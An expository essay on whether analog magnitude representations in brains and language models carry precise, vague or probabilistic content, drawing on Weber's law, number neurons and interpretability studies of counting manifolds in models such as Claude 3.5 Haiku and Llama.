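# Imprecision and vagueness in what points on neural magnitude manifolds represent

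## Analog magnitudes, Weber's law and feature manifolds

Brains and artificial neural networks often represent a quantity, such as a number of objects, a length or a duration, with a pattern of activity that changes smoothly as the quantity changes. Psychologists call this an analog magnitude representation. Researchers who study the insides of language models describe a similar arrangement geometrically, with the patterns for different values lying along a curve they call a feature manifold. The pattern usually varies a little even when the quantity is the same, so estimates based on it contain errors, which are often larger for larger quantities. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what such a pattern represents.

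Suppose a screen flashes 42 dots, too briefly for anyone to count them. A display of 40 or 45 dots would often have produced nearly the same state in the viewer's brain. That state might represent exactly 42, with noise causing the viewer to confuse 42 with 40 or 45. It might instead represent "about 42", which 40 and 45 also satisfy, or a probability distribution that peaks near 42 and gives 40 and 45 almost as much weight. The same question arises for language models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters on a line of text along a curve, with similar counts close together.

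### Content, vehicle and target

The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical or computational state that carries it, such as a pattern of firing across neurons or the list of numbers (an activation vector) at one stage of a language model. Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes the vehicle as a physical state that has causal powers and produces behavior. The *content* is how the representation presents the world as being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* likens content to the contents of a newspaper story rather than the contents of a bucket.

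Philosophers usually specify a representation's content by its *accuracy conditions*, the conditions under which things are as the representation presents them. Susanna Siegel defends this approach for visual experience, in work discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For example, "exactly 42" is accurate only of a display with 42 dots, while "about 42" is also accurate of one with 41.

The last term is the *target*, the thing to which a system applies a representation on a given occasion. Here it is the collection of dots on the screen. In *Representations, targets, and attitudes* (1996), the philosopher Robert Cummins develops a theory of error in which a representation is in error when its content doesn't fit its target.

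Suppose 42 dots happen to produce a state that 45 dots usually produce. The vehicle and the target are the same under all three answers, but the answers differ on whether the viewer has misrepresented the display. If the state's content is "exactly 45", the viewer has. If it is "about 45", the viewer probably has not. If it is a probability distribution, one display can't make it simply right or wrong, and its accuracy has to be judged by how much probability it gave to 42 and how accurate such probabilities are over many displays.

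### What makes a representation analog

There are competing accounts of what "analog" means. On the continuity account, whose classic version is Nelson Goodman's (1968), a representation is analog if it belongs to a scheme in which there is a third mark between any two. Marking someone's height on a rope is an example. On the mirroring account, which Corey Maley develops from work by David Lewis, the vehicle must have some magnitude that rises or falls with the quantity it represents. In *Icons, Magnitudes, and Their Parts*, Maley (2023) gives the example of a mercury thermometer, where a taller column stands for a higher temperature, whereas the digits "34" on an electronic display need not be bigger than "33" in any respect.

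A watch whose second hand ticks once per second is analog on the mirroring account, because the angle of the hand mirrors the time, but not on the continuity account, because the hand moves in steps. Maley thinks discrete analog devices are common enough to count against the continuity account. The mirroring account is also more useful for number perception because it helps to explain which errors people make, as the next part shows.

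The ticking hand raises the question about the dots on a smaller scale. If we round to the nearest second, every moment between 14.5 and 15.5 seconds corresponds to the same tick. We could say that the tick represents many individual moments that are equivalent for everyday purposes, or that it represents one thing, the whole set of those moments. Maley describes both options without choosing between them. He does insist that resolution is a property of the type of representation, not of time itself, so a coarse watch and a fine stopwatch can represent the same thing.

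### Weber's law and the standard model

Humans and many other animals can judge roughly how many things there are without counting. Psychologists attribute this ability to an *approximate number system* (ANS), which characteristically follows Weber's law, meaning that how well an observer can tell two magnitudes apart depends on their ratio. As Clarke and Beck explain in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, it is easier to tell 8 from 10 than 10 from 12, though both pairs differ by two, and 10 is as easy to tell from 5 as from 20. They also describe an experiment in which six-month-old infants who had grown used to seeing 8 dots regained interest when shown 16 or 4, but not 12.

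In the usual model, a display of *n* items produces an internal estimate that varies from trial to trial. The estimates follow a bell-shaped normal distribution centered on *n*, with standard deviation

SD = w × n

The number *w* is the *Weber fraction*, which Halberda (2016) describes in *Epistemic Limitations and Precise Estimates in Analog Magnitude Representation* as a scaling factor that sets how fast the spread grows along the whole number line. With w = 0.2, estimates of 42 dots have a standard deviation of 8.4, so about a third of them fall below 34 or above 50.

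To decide which of two displays has more dots, the observer compares two such estimates, and errs when the noise has reversed their order. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal. Its mean is n1 − n2 and its standard deviation is w√(n1² + n2²). The chance of a correct answer is therefore

P(correct) = Φ(|n1 − n2| / (w√(n1² + n2²)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Dietrich, Huber and Nuerk (2015), in *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*, give the same formula in a slightly different notation.

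A Weber fraction of 0.2 is realistic for adults. *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* (2024) found an average of 0.2 in its dot-comparison task, and *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* (Park and Starns, 2015) found a median of 0.16 among 110 students, with a range of 0.081 to 0.41. For 8 against 10, the formula divides the difference, 2, by 0.2 × √164, or about 2.56. The result is 0.78, and Φ(0.78) gives an accuracy of about 78%. For 10 against 12, the difference is still 2 but the divisor grows to 3.12, so accuracy drops to about 74%. For 16 against 20, the difference and the divisor are both twice what they were for 8 against 10, so accuracy is again 78%. For 42 against 45, it is only about 60%.

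The formula contains no cut-off. Halberda points out that the model predicts better-than-chance performance for any two different numbers, however close. Psychologists find a "just-noticeable difference" by picking a criterion, say 75% correct, and a different criterion would give a different threshold. In data from more than 10,000 people aged 10 to 85, accuracy fell smoothly as the ratio got harder, without dropping to chance, and a pigeon in a 1965 experiment was about 70% correct at 45 against 50. The hardest trials in the large human sample were comparisons like 7 against 8, so the claim about much closer pairs depends on the model. Taken literally, the formula with w = 0.2 gives 50.01% for 10,000 against 10,001, and detecting that advantage would take tens of millions of trials.

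If Halberda is right, the viewer can tell any other number from 42 given enough trials, though numbers closer to 42 take more. Any limits on the range of numbers covered by the "about 42" reading would then have to come from something other than the viewer's inability to tell those numbers from 42.

Weber's law also supports the claim that the vehicles are analog in the mirroring sense. In *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, Beck (2023) compares how noise would affect two kinds of code. Suppose a neural firing rate increases with the length of a line, and a 40-inch line usually produces 40 spikes per second but sometimes 39 or 41. Noise then turns the state for 40 into the state for a neighboring length, which is the kind of confusion that people show. Suppose instead that the brain stored the length in binary, as 101000. If noise flips digits at random, turning 40 into 32 (100000)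 takes one flip and turning it into 39 (100111) takes four, so 32 would be the likelier error. Beck concedes that someone could choose the noise in a digital code to reproduce Weber's law, but this would take ad hoc assumptions, whereas the mirroring code needs only noise of a suitable form.

### Two codes that produce the same errors

What form of noise is suitable depends on the spacing of the code. In the model above, the internal scale is linear: 10, 20 and 30 sit at equal distances, and the noise grows with the number. A rival model places numbers at their logarithms and keeps the noise constant. Large numbers then crowd together, and the distance between two of them is log n1 − log n2, which depends only on their ratio. With a noise level of *w* at every point, accuracy is Φ(|ln n1 − ln n2| / (√2 × w)). The predictions for w = 0.2 are very close:

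| Comparison | Linear scale, growing noise | Logarithmic scale, constant noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 against 10 | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| 8 against 10 | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| 10 against 12 | 73.9% | 74.0% |
| 16 against 20 | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| 42 against 45 | 59.6% | 59.6% |

No realistic experiment on accuracy would distinguish between these columns. The problem also arises outside human number judgments. In *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence* (2015), a study of rats making perceptual decisions, the behavioral results could not distinguish between the two explanations.

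Accuracy alone does not determine which code an observer uses, but response times can help, given extra assumptions about how the observer decides. Park and Starns compared pairs of displays with the same gap but different totals, such as 12 against 9 and 21 against 18. With the larger totals, accuracy fell from 85% to 76%, and responses slowed from 526 to 538 milliseconds. In their model of how evidence builds up toward a decision, growing noise around an unchanged average should have made responses faster, so they favor the logarithmic scale. That inference depends on the decision model being right, and the slowing is small.

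### From tuned neurons to feature manifolds

Recordings from neurons offer more direct evidence. Some neurons in humans, monkeys and crows respond most strongly to one preferred number and progressively less to numbers farther from it. A neuron tuned to 7 often fires for 6 or 8 items too, and occasionally for 5 or 9. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) reports that the tuning widens as the preferred number grows, and that the tuning curves are symmetric on a logarithmic scale. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* (2021) found the same widening in numerosity maps in the human brain.

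Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026), in *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, trained two macaques to look at a number from one to five and then make that many hand movements. Of the 247 parietal neurons they recorded, 85 were selective for number alone while the animals planned their movements. A classifier using the whole population's activity identified the right number 66.5% of the time, against 20% by chance. Its accuracy was 99.6% for one but only 41.3% for four, and most of its errors were off by one. The monkeys' errors followed the same pattern.

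Some number-sensitive neurons have no preferred value. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (2007) describes cells whose firing rises or falls with the number of items. Firing correlated slightly better with a linear scale in the rising cells and with a logarithmic scale in the falling cells. In pigeons, *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (2026) found that discriminability was most even on a logarithmic scale. The neural evidence leans toward a compressed scale but is not uniform.

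If we record the firing rates of a hundred such neurons when the animal sees one dot, the rates are the coordinates of a point in a hundred-dimensional space. Two dots give a nearby point, three dots another, and as the number of dots grows, the point traces a curve. The same construction works for a language model, with activations in place of firing rates.

A *feature manifold* is a curve or surface of this kind, along which a represented quantity varies smoothly. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) formalize this idea in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance defined between them, and propose that the values match points in activation space one-to-one and continuously. Years would then lie along a line that may bend, and hues around a loop. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they found the years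 1900 to 1999 along a winding curve in nearly perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99).

Such curves can also affect what a model does. When Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, pushed a model's activations from their average position for "Wednesday" toward that for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. They warn that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

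The one-to-one matching between values and points doesn't establish that the points represent exact values. Modell and colleagues allow for error in how real activations fit the ideal shape, and the matching only describes how the vehicles are arranged. The point matched with 42 could still carry the content "about 42", much as the tick at 15 might stand for a whole second's worth of moments.

### Four things "imprecise" can mean

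Textbooks picture the approximate number system as a row of bell curves that get wider as the numbers get larger. Each curve could represent the spread of estimates over many trials, the response of one neuron to many different numbers, or the content of a single state on a single trial. Calling all three "imprecise" hides the differences between them.

Scatter is variation in the representational vehicles. The same 42 dots produce somewhat different neural states on different occasions, as in Beck's example of the firing rates. The content of each state can still be exact. A bathroom scale with a loose spring may read 70.3 kilograms one minute and 70.9 the next, but each reading is exact to one decimal place.

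Content can also be coarse, and this doesn't require any scatter. Clarke and Beck note that one can represent the coins in a pocket as "exactly six" or as "approximately six", and that both represent their number. Beck suggests modeling the perception of seven strokes with a set of possible scenes containing roughly five to nine strokes, any of which would make it accurate, and the perception of 27 with a wider set, perhaps 20 to 34. (Philosophers compare this with representing something as red without representing which shade of red.)

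A system may also represent its own uncertainty. Scatter exists whether or not the system keeps track of it, whereas represented uncertainty is available for the system to use. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied language-model activations that correspond to normal distributions, in which the mean and the spread are separate coordinates of the manifold. With the spread held at 100, linear readouts distinguished nine means between 300 and 700, with accuracy reaching 0.99 in one layer. Halberda similarly argues that the width of the approximate number system's bell curves signals confidence in a precise estimate, and that psychologists have mistaken this width for error.

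A content is vague when it lacks sharp boundaries. "About 42" seems to have borderline cases, perhaps 48 or 50 dots, where it is unsettled whether the representation is accurate. "Between 35 and 49" is coarse but has sharp boundaries, because a display of 49 dots satisfies it and a display of 50 does not.

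## How language models lay out counts and magnitudes

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of a fixed width. A language model that predicts such text has to predict where each line will end, which depends on how many characters the line already holds. But the model receives tokens rather than characters. Tokens are words or parts of words coded as integers, and the integers don't indicate length. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the character count despite this.

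### Counting characters to the end of a line

They took prose from many sources, removed the line breaks, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within a set width. The widths ran from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five, and Haiku had to infer each text's width from its earlier lines. One sample is the Gettysburg Address at a width of 40. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters. The next word, "fathers", would have brought it to 42, so the width must be between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, which leaves only 40 and 41. At every width they tried, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

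A text determines exactly how many characters have passed since the last line break, though it may only narrow the line width down to a range. In this dataset, the character count runs from 1 to 150. For each count, the researchers averaged Haiku's activations at an early layer over all the tokens with that count. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and found that six directions held 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, ordered by count, that looks like a helix in the first three.

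Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise. If the counts lay along a straight ray, either the vectors for high counts would be enormous or neighboring counts would be too close to tell apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep them apart but take up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbors distinguishable without very long vectors. The curve also causes some interference, which they call "ringing". The vector for one count resembles those of its neighbors, points away from those somewhat farther off, and slightly resembles those farther still. Nobody proposes that the point for 42 means "about 42, or just possibly some quite different number", as it would if similarity between points were a direct guide to content.

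They also broke the activations down into features, which are directions that an algorithm finds without anyone specifying what to look for. Ten of these features track the character count. Each is active over a band of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. The bands get wider as the count rises, as the tuning curves of number neurons do. Combining the ten features closely reproduces the curve through the 150 averages, with slight kinks.

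### Moving the count

A researcher can find structure in a network that the network doesn't use. To check whether Haiku uses the directions that carry the count, Gurnee and colleagues deleted them from an early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere.

They also changed the count directly. In a text with lines of up to 50 characters, the last line had reached 42 characters and the next word was going to be "aluminum". With its space, that word would bring the line to 51 characters, one too many, so the correct prediction is a line break. At the last two tokens, and in three early layers, the researchers replaced the activation as follows:

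new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

They used counts six lower for the second-to-last token, to keep the two tokens consistent. Varying *c* changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they made the change only within the six dimensions of the curve.

Later layers therefore respond to position along the curve. All three views of content predict this, because a line with exactly 20, about 20, or probably 20 characters would have plenty of room for "aluminum". The formula also preserves the original activation's difference from the average for 42, so the experiment moves a point along the curve without making it more typical.

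The aluminum example calls for a precise count. At 41 characters the word would just have fit, and Haiku correctly gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Yet when the researchers trained probes (simple classifiers that read information out of activations) to predict the exact count after layer 1, the root mean squared error was 5 characters. One correct close case is weak evidence that later processing sharpens the estimate, but there is other evidence. The estimate from five attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) in the first layer explained 93% of the variance in the true count, and the estimate from eleven heads in the first two layers explained 97%.

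Another group of heads then compares the count with the line width. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. One head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but the group's combined output distinguishes the two. How precise the count appears therefore depends on which part of the network we look at.

### Four summaries of one estimate

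Gurnee and colleagues describe four ways to summarize Haiku's estimate of the count from a single activation. They treat these as complementary perspectives on one object, which is reasonable for their purposes. But the summaries suggest different answers about what the activation represents.

One option is to list how active each of the ten features is. A single feature that is active from 35 to 55 characters seems to represent a range. The whole pattern is much less natural to read that way, because two overlapping features narrow the range and their relative strengths can mark a position between them.

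A second summary is the activation's position in the six-dimensional subspace, where nearby activations have similar counts. This relates activations to one another without assigning a count to any of them, so it is compatible with every view.

We could instead find the point on the curve nearest to the activation, read off its count, and treat the length of the vector within the subspace as the model's confidence. This fits the precise-value view well, because the activation represents one number and the confidence in that number is measured separately.

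The fourth summary uses 150 probes, one for each possible count. Each probe gives the activation a score *s*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(150))]

The result is a probability distribution over counts. If its spread matched the probes' typical error of 5 characters, the most likely count would get only about 8%, and neighboring counts would get slightly less. We would expect this on the distribution view.

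The last two summaries are similar. Suppose the probes for 42 and 45 give scores of 2 and 1. The odds in favor of 42 over 45 are then e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Doubling the length of the activation vector doubles the scores to 4 and 2 (ignoring any constant terms in the probes) and raises the odds to about 7.4 to 1. A longer vector thus gives a more sharply peaked distribution, so "one value plus a confidence" may be shorthand for that distribution. The two summaries would differ for an activation midway between distant stretches of the curve, because the nearest-point rule would pick one stretch while the probabilities could have two peaks.

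Neither summary shows that Haiku tracks confidence. The researchers trained the probes on the correct counts, which rewards a probe for spreading its probabilities to match the scatter in the data. A probe trained this way would produce a spread-out distribution even if each activation represented exactly one count, often the wrong one. For vector length, we would want to know whether longer vectors go with smaller errors and whether later layers rely on them more. Gurnee and colleagues list how the model accounts for uncertainty in its counting among the questions they did not study.

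### The same curve in open models

Anthropic does not publish Haiku's weights, so other groups have looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. The broadest attempt is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. It fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer of seven models, and then analyzed the averages at the layer where the probe did best. In these results for six of the models, R² is the share of the variance in the true count that the probe explains:

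| Model | Best layer | Probe R², single tokens | Variance of the averages in three components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The averages form smooth, ordered curves in the models where the probe does well. Llama and Gemma-2 also have hill-shaped features like Haiku's, with peaks across almost the whole range of counts. The exception is GPT-2, whose curve is less coherent. Models in its family predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks, compared with 78% for Gemma-2-9B. Size doesn't explain the gap, because Pythia-410m reached 64% and is much smaller than the largest GPT-2. T-Tech suspects the gap comes from differences in how much formatted text the models were trained on.

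Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found the same helix-like curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Three components contained 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Deleting those components raised the average error in placing line breaks from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150. Deleting three random directions had no effect. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, identified a mechanism in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that estimates how many tokens remain before a goal, for example when writing a sentence of a set length. This mechanism uses the same geometric arrangement as Haiku's line breaking.

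There is good evidence that the curve exists, but its exact shape may partly reflect how researchers sampled the counts. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, T-Tech found that the helix makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character width of the texts. Todd and colleagues also found a full turn of 155 characters when they used counts up to 150. When they extended the range to 300, the curve did not make a second turn in the same three dimensions, and an ideal helix fitted the activations much less well.

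### Averages and single activations

Every curve described so far passes through averages. The 95% figure for Haiku means that six dimensions capture most of the differences among 150 averages. But a network computes only with single activations, and the figure doesn't measure how close any of those comes to the curve.

Averaging many activations removes the scatter among them. Suppose that estimates from single activations have a standard deviation of 5 characters, in line with the error of Haiku's probes. The average of 1,000 such estimates has a standard deviation of 5/√1,000, or about 0.16, so the averages for 42 and 43 will be clearly distinct and in the right order. But someone who had to decide from one activation whether the count was 42 or 43 would be right only about 54% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. A curve through 150 ordered averages is therefore no evidence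 that a single activation specifies one of 150 values.

In Gemma-3-4B, three components account for 98.2% of the variance of the averages, the highest figure in the table, but the probe explains only 49% of the variance in the counts of single tokens. Part of the shortfall may come from using a linear probe on a curved code.

Todd and colleagues found that in Llama, an ideal helix captured 69% of the variance over individual tokens with counts from 20 to 150. The remaining 31% arises because the true curve is not a perfect helix and because tokens with the same count are scattered around it. Scatter of this kind is normal in language models. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) grouped activations by the next token in the text. Differences within the groups made up 79% to 91% of the total variance in every model tested except GPT-2 XL, where they made up 69%. These percentages don't carry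 over to the counting curve, because the groups are defined by next tokens and not by counts, but they show how much an activation can vary while one property stays fixed.

Bassi and Tomar (2026) give the same warning about their own curves in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. Averages can lie along a line even when the individual activations are widely spread or fall into several clusters with nothing in between. If the activations are clustered, the average would be a point the network never produces.

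"The point on the curve" is usually an idealization, because a real activation lies off the curve. We need a rule to connect the activation to a count, such as the nearest-point rule or a softmax over probes. Choosing between these rules already favors one view of what the activation represents.

Todd and colleagues tested whether activations would work better if they lay exactly on the curve. They trained small additions to Llama that pulled its activations toward the ideal helix, without training on its line breaks. The helix then captured 93% of the variance, and the average error in placing breaks, over widths up to 300, fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the adjusted helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the benefit must have come from changes that the training caused elsewhere in the activations. Deleting the helix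 coordinates from the original model also had little effect at widths up to 150, unlike deleting the three principal components. Llama apparently reads the count from slightly different directions than those in which researchers find the cleanest helix.

For the same reason, a probe's error may not reflect the network's own precision. Counts spread evenly from 1 to 150 have a standard deviation of about 43, so an R² of 0.79 corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters. Llama's line breaks at that width were off by only 7.6 characters on average. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that later layers can extract more information than a linear probe does.

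### Noise in a network without randomness

Gurnee and colleagues take the probes' error of 5 characters as a sign of "some intrinsic noise" in the representation. But running a language model twice on the same text produces the same activations, apart from small numerical effects such as rounding. Randomness normally enters only afterwards, when the software draws the next token from the model's output probabilities. So one text yields one point, without the trial-to-trial scatter found in brains.

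The scatter appears when we collect many different texts that all have 42 characters since the last line break. It arises partly because Haiku's early heads mostly estimate the count by multiplying the number of tokens by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. A line of many short words and a line of a few long ones can end up at different points even when they have the same number of characters.

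To apply the standard model of number perception (SD = w × n) to a language model, we have to choose a set of texts first, and the spread will depend on the choice. Five similar sentences may produce a tight cluster, and a thousand web pages a loose one. (Experiments on people involve choices about the displays too, but there the spread doesn't vanish when a display is repeated.)

Errors also repeat. If a particular 42-character line puts Haiku's state at the point typical of 45, it will do so every time. Someone who holds the precise-value view can still say that the state wrongly represents the count as exactly 45, but they would have to attribute the error to the counting method, because no random noise moved the state away from 42.

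Two activations with the same count can differ because they carry different information about the rest of the text, so some of the scatter isn't error. Haiku, for example, has three features that respond to roughly the same counts, from about 20 to 45 characters. One responds at all line widths, another mainly in texts with long lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

### Weber's law and printed numbers

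To count characters, a model has to work out a quantity that isn't written in the text. Models also read numbers that are written out, and their representations of these numbers have their own geometry. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether this geometry follows Weber's law in two main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli added a third, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, after registering the study's plan.

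The study used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to a year, and 14 distances from one meter to 1,000 kilometers. It placed each in five carrier sentences, such as "The number 47 is a quantity", and averaged the activations over the five. It then compared the distances between these averages with those predicted by a linear scale and by a logarithmic scale.

The logarithmic prediction did better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of two models, three types of quantity and the 16 later layers. For numbers in Llama, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 with the linear one. The gap was smaller in Qwen. Cacioli attributes the logarithmic pattern to training data, in which small numbers are much more common than large ones. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of integers fell with size roughly as a power law, and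 theories of efficient coding predict logarithmic compression for such inputs. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since nobody retrained the models on different data.

The behavioral results were less uniform. The models had to say which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stood for the larger quantity. Llama was right 78.5% of the time. Its estimated Weber fraction of 0.20 is within the human range, but the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36, so the match could easily be luck. Qwen's estimate was 0.18, with an even wider interval. Mistral's was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. Mistral also chose by the options' position when it compared plain numerals such as 47 and 83, scoring 50%, so its Weber fraction may reflect trouble with the question format more than its representations.

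Even for Llama, the resemblance to human number perception is limited. A Weber fraction of 0.2 in the standard model implies about 57% accuracy when one number is 5% larger than the other, and over 99.9% when it is three times as large. Llama's accuracy at those ratios was 75% and 89%, so it did better than a noisy magnitude sense would on the hard pairs and worse on the easy ones. This may be because it often retrieves the exact numbers but sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to magnitude.

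Llama has access to exact values. All but one of the 26 test numbers are single tokens in its vocabulary, and it chose the larger of two plain numerals 99.9% of the time. Qwen did equally well. A model can therefore represent numbers along a logarithmic curve and still distinguish them almost perfectly, so compression alone doesn't make a representation approximate. Qwen was also much more confident than Llama on the main comparison task, but its accuracy still depended on the ratio, which shows that a model can make ratio-dependent errors without expressing uncertainty.

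The registered prediction that precision would fall as magnitude grew failed. It held for numbers in Llama but not in Mistral or Qwen, and not for distances. I would not read much into this failure, 

because the study defined precision as the inverse of the distance between the activations for neighboring test numbers. On the usual understanding, values that lie farther apart are easier to distinguish, so a larger distance would mean more precision and not less.

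Both main models performed at chance on durations and distances, even though the geometry was as orderly as for numbers. The questions mixed units, asking for instance about "1 year" and "200 days", and the activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were not close together. The models may therefore have failed to convert the units, rather than being unable to use their magnitude curves. The plan called for a single-unit version in that event, but Cacioli didn't run it.

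A last experiment shifted activations along the direction that best tracked magnitude and measured how much the models' choices changed, compared with shifts in random directions. In an early layer of Llama, the magnitude direction had 4.1 times the effect of a random one. In a late layer, where the logarithmic geometry was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. Mistral showed a smaller difference, with ratios of 2.9 in the early layer and 2.3 in the late one. Late layers might still use magnitude in a way that a shift along one straight direction doesn't reveal. But the layer with the clearest logarithmic geometry may not be the one where magnitude most affects the model's answers, so it may be a poor place to look for what the model represents when it compares two numbers.

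In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, a follow-up on the same data, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the scatter grows with magnitude, as it does in animals. Cacioli measured how much the activations for each number differed across the five carrier sentences. Along the magnitude direction, this scatter instead shrank slightly as the numbers grew, roughly in proportion to n^−0.19 in Llama and n^−0.21 in Mistral.

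That conclusion depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, constant scatter produces Weber's law. If the magnitude direction is logarithmic, as the earlier study found, a small step along it corresponds to a change in the number proportional to *n*. Scatter proportional to *n*^−0.19 on that scale then becomes proportional to *n* × *n*^−0.19, or *n*^0.81, in ordinary numbers, which grows almost as fast as Weber's law requires. There is also little data, with only five sentences per number, and Cacioli notes that differences between sentences are only a stand-in for noise. Small numbers also occur in more varied contexts in ordinary text, which could explain why their activations vary more.

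### When numbers do not form a curve

Bassi and Tomar looked for curves in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They studied how deeply brackets are nested, how far code is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of printed numbers. For brackets and table columns, a single component accounted for over 90% of the variance of the averages. For indentation and table rows, it usually took more than one component to reach that share.

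Number size was the irregular case. It took four or five components to reach 90%, and the averages had no clear order, although a linear probe recovered some information about size (R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on new examples). Features that responded to number size did so erratically.

The 90% figure makes the bracket result look stronger than it is. In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 stood apart. In such a case, one component can dominate just by separating "no brackets" from "some brackets", even if it barely distinguishes between the nonzero depths.

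Bassi and Tomar's finding about numbers seems to conflict with Cacioli's orderly logarithmic scale, but the two studies averaged over different texts. Cacioli placed each number in the same five sentences. Bassi and Tomar took numbers from web text and grouped them by order of magnitude, so a year such as 1999 and a price of $4,500 counted as the same value. An average over such a mixed group may carry little information about size. Whether printed numbers appear to lie on a curve could therefore depend on the texts researchers average over, as well as on the model.

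## The view that a point represents one precise value

On the precise-value view, every state of the approximate number system represents exactly one number. The imprecision lies only in how reliably displays produce the right state.

The psychologist Halberda has defended this view in detail. He argues against a common reading of the textbook bell curves, that the system treats two numbers as the same when their curves overlap heavily. One of his examples of this reading comes from the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, who wrote in 2009 that "the difference between eight and nine is not experienced at all" because the two cannot be discriminated.

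### Telling 50 dots from 51

If Carey were right, accuracy should drop to 50% at some ratio and stay there. In Halberda's human and pigeon data, it falls smoothly instead. In one study, many children did drop to chance on the hardest ratios, but he thinks they gave up because the long run of hard trials discouraged them. Giving up is a failure of performance and doesn't show that the children couldn't represent the difference. His analogy is a person in a field on a foggy night who can barely tell a sleeping cow from a boulder, but whose ideas of the two are still perfectly distinct.

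In *Successful Discrimination of Tiny Numerical Differences*, Sanford and Halberda (2023) tested whether people stay above chance on much closer pairs. They showed 410 adults pairs such as 20 and 21 dots, or 50 and 51, with 56 trials for each of four hard comparisons. The display with more dots had less total surface area on half of the trials, so area alone would not have helped. People were right 51.3% of the time for 50 against 51, a tiny advantage but very unlikely to be luck with so many participants. The advantage came mainly from those who saw the displays one after the other, who scored 52.0%. Those who saw them side by side, with half the total viewing time, scored 50.5%, which was not significantly above chance.

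They also fitted a rival model in which people guess at random once a comparison gets too close. The standard model did better for 398 of the 410 participants. When they fitted everyone's answers together, the rival model's best cut-off was at around the comparison of 250 with 251, which is almost no cut-off.

People did slightly worse at comparing 50 with 51 than the standard model predicts. With the Weber fraction (0.157) and the rate of blind guessing (21%) that best matched the group, the model predicts about 52.8% correct answers. Still, the experiment found some sensitivity at a ratio where many researchers expected none.

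This is good evidence against Carey's claim, but it doesn't show that the states have exact contents. Imagine a device with only two states, one for "50 or fewer" and one for "more than 50", driven by noisy signals with the same Weber fraction of 0.157. A display of 50 dots puts it in the upper state half the time, and a display of 51 does so about 55% of the time. If the device chooses the display that produced the higher state as the one with more dots, and guesses when they tie, it will be right on 52.5% of trials. A system that compared the full signals would be right on 53.6%. So a system can distinguish 50 from 51 over many trials without having any state that means "exactly 50" or "exactly 51". Halberda himself leaves open how finely the approximate number system divides up numbers. He claims that neither the width of the bell curves nor the just-noticeable difference settles the question.

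### Walking toward a wall with closed eyes

Halberda's positive argument starts from a different magnitude, distance. Someone who starts 9 to 15 feet from a wall and walks slowly toward it with their eyes closed becomes less and less sure how far they have come. Halberda expects the bump of neural activity for their position to widen as they become less sure. Nobody has run exactly this experiment, but rats' position-coding neurons behave this way when the animals explore a familiar arena in the dark.

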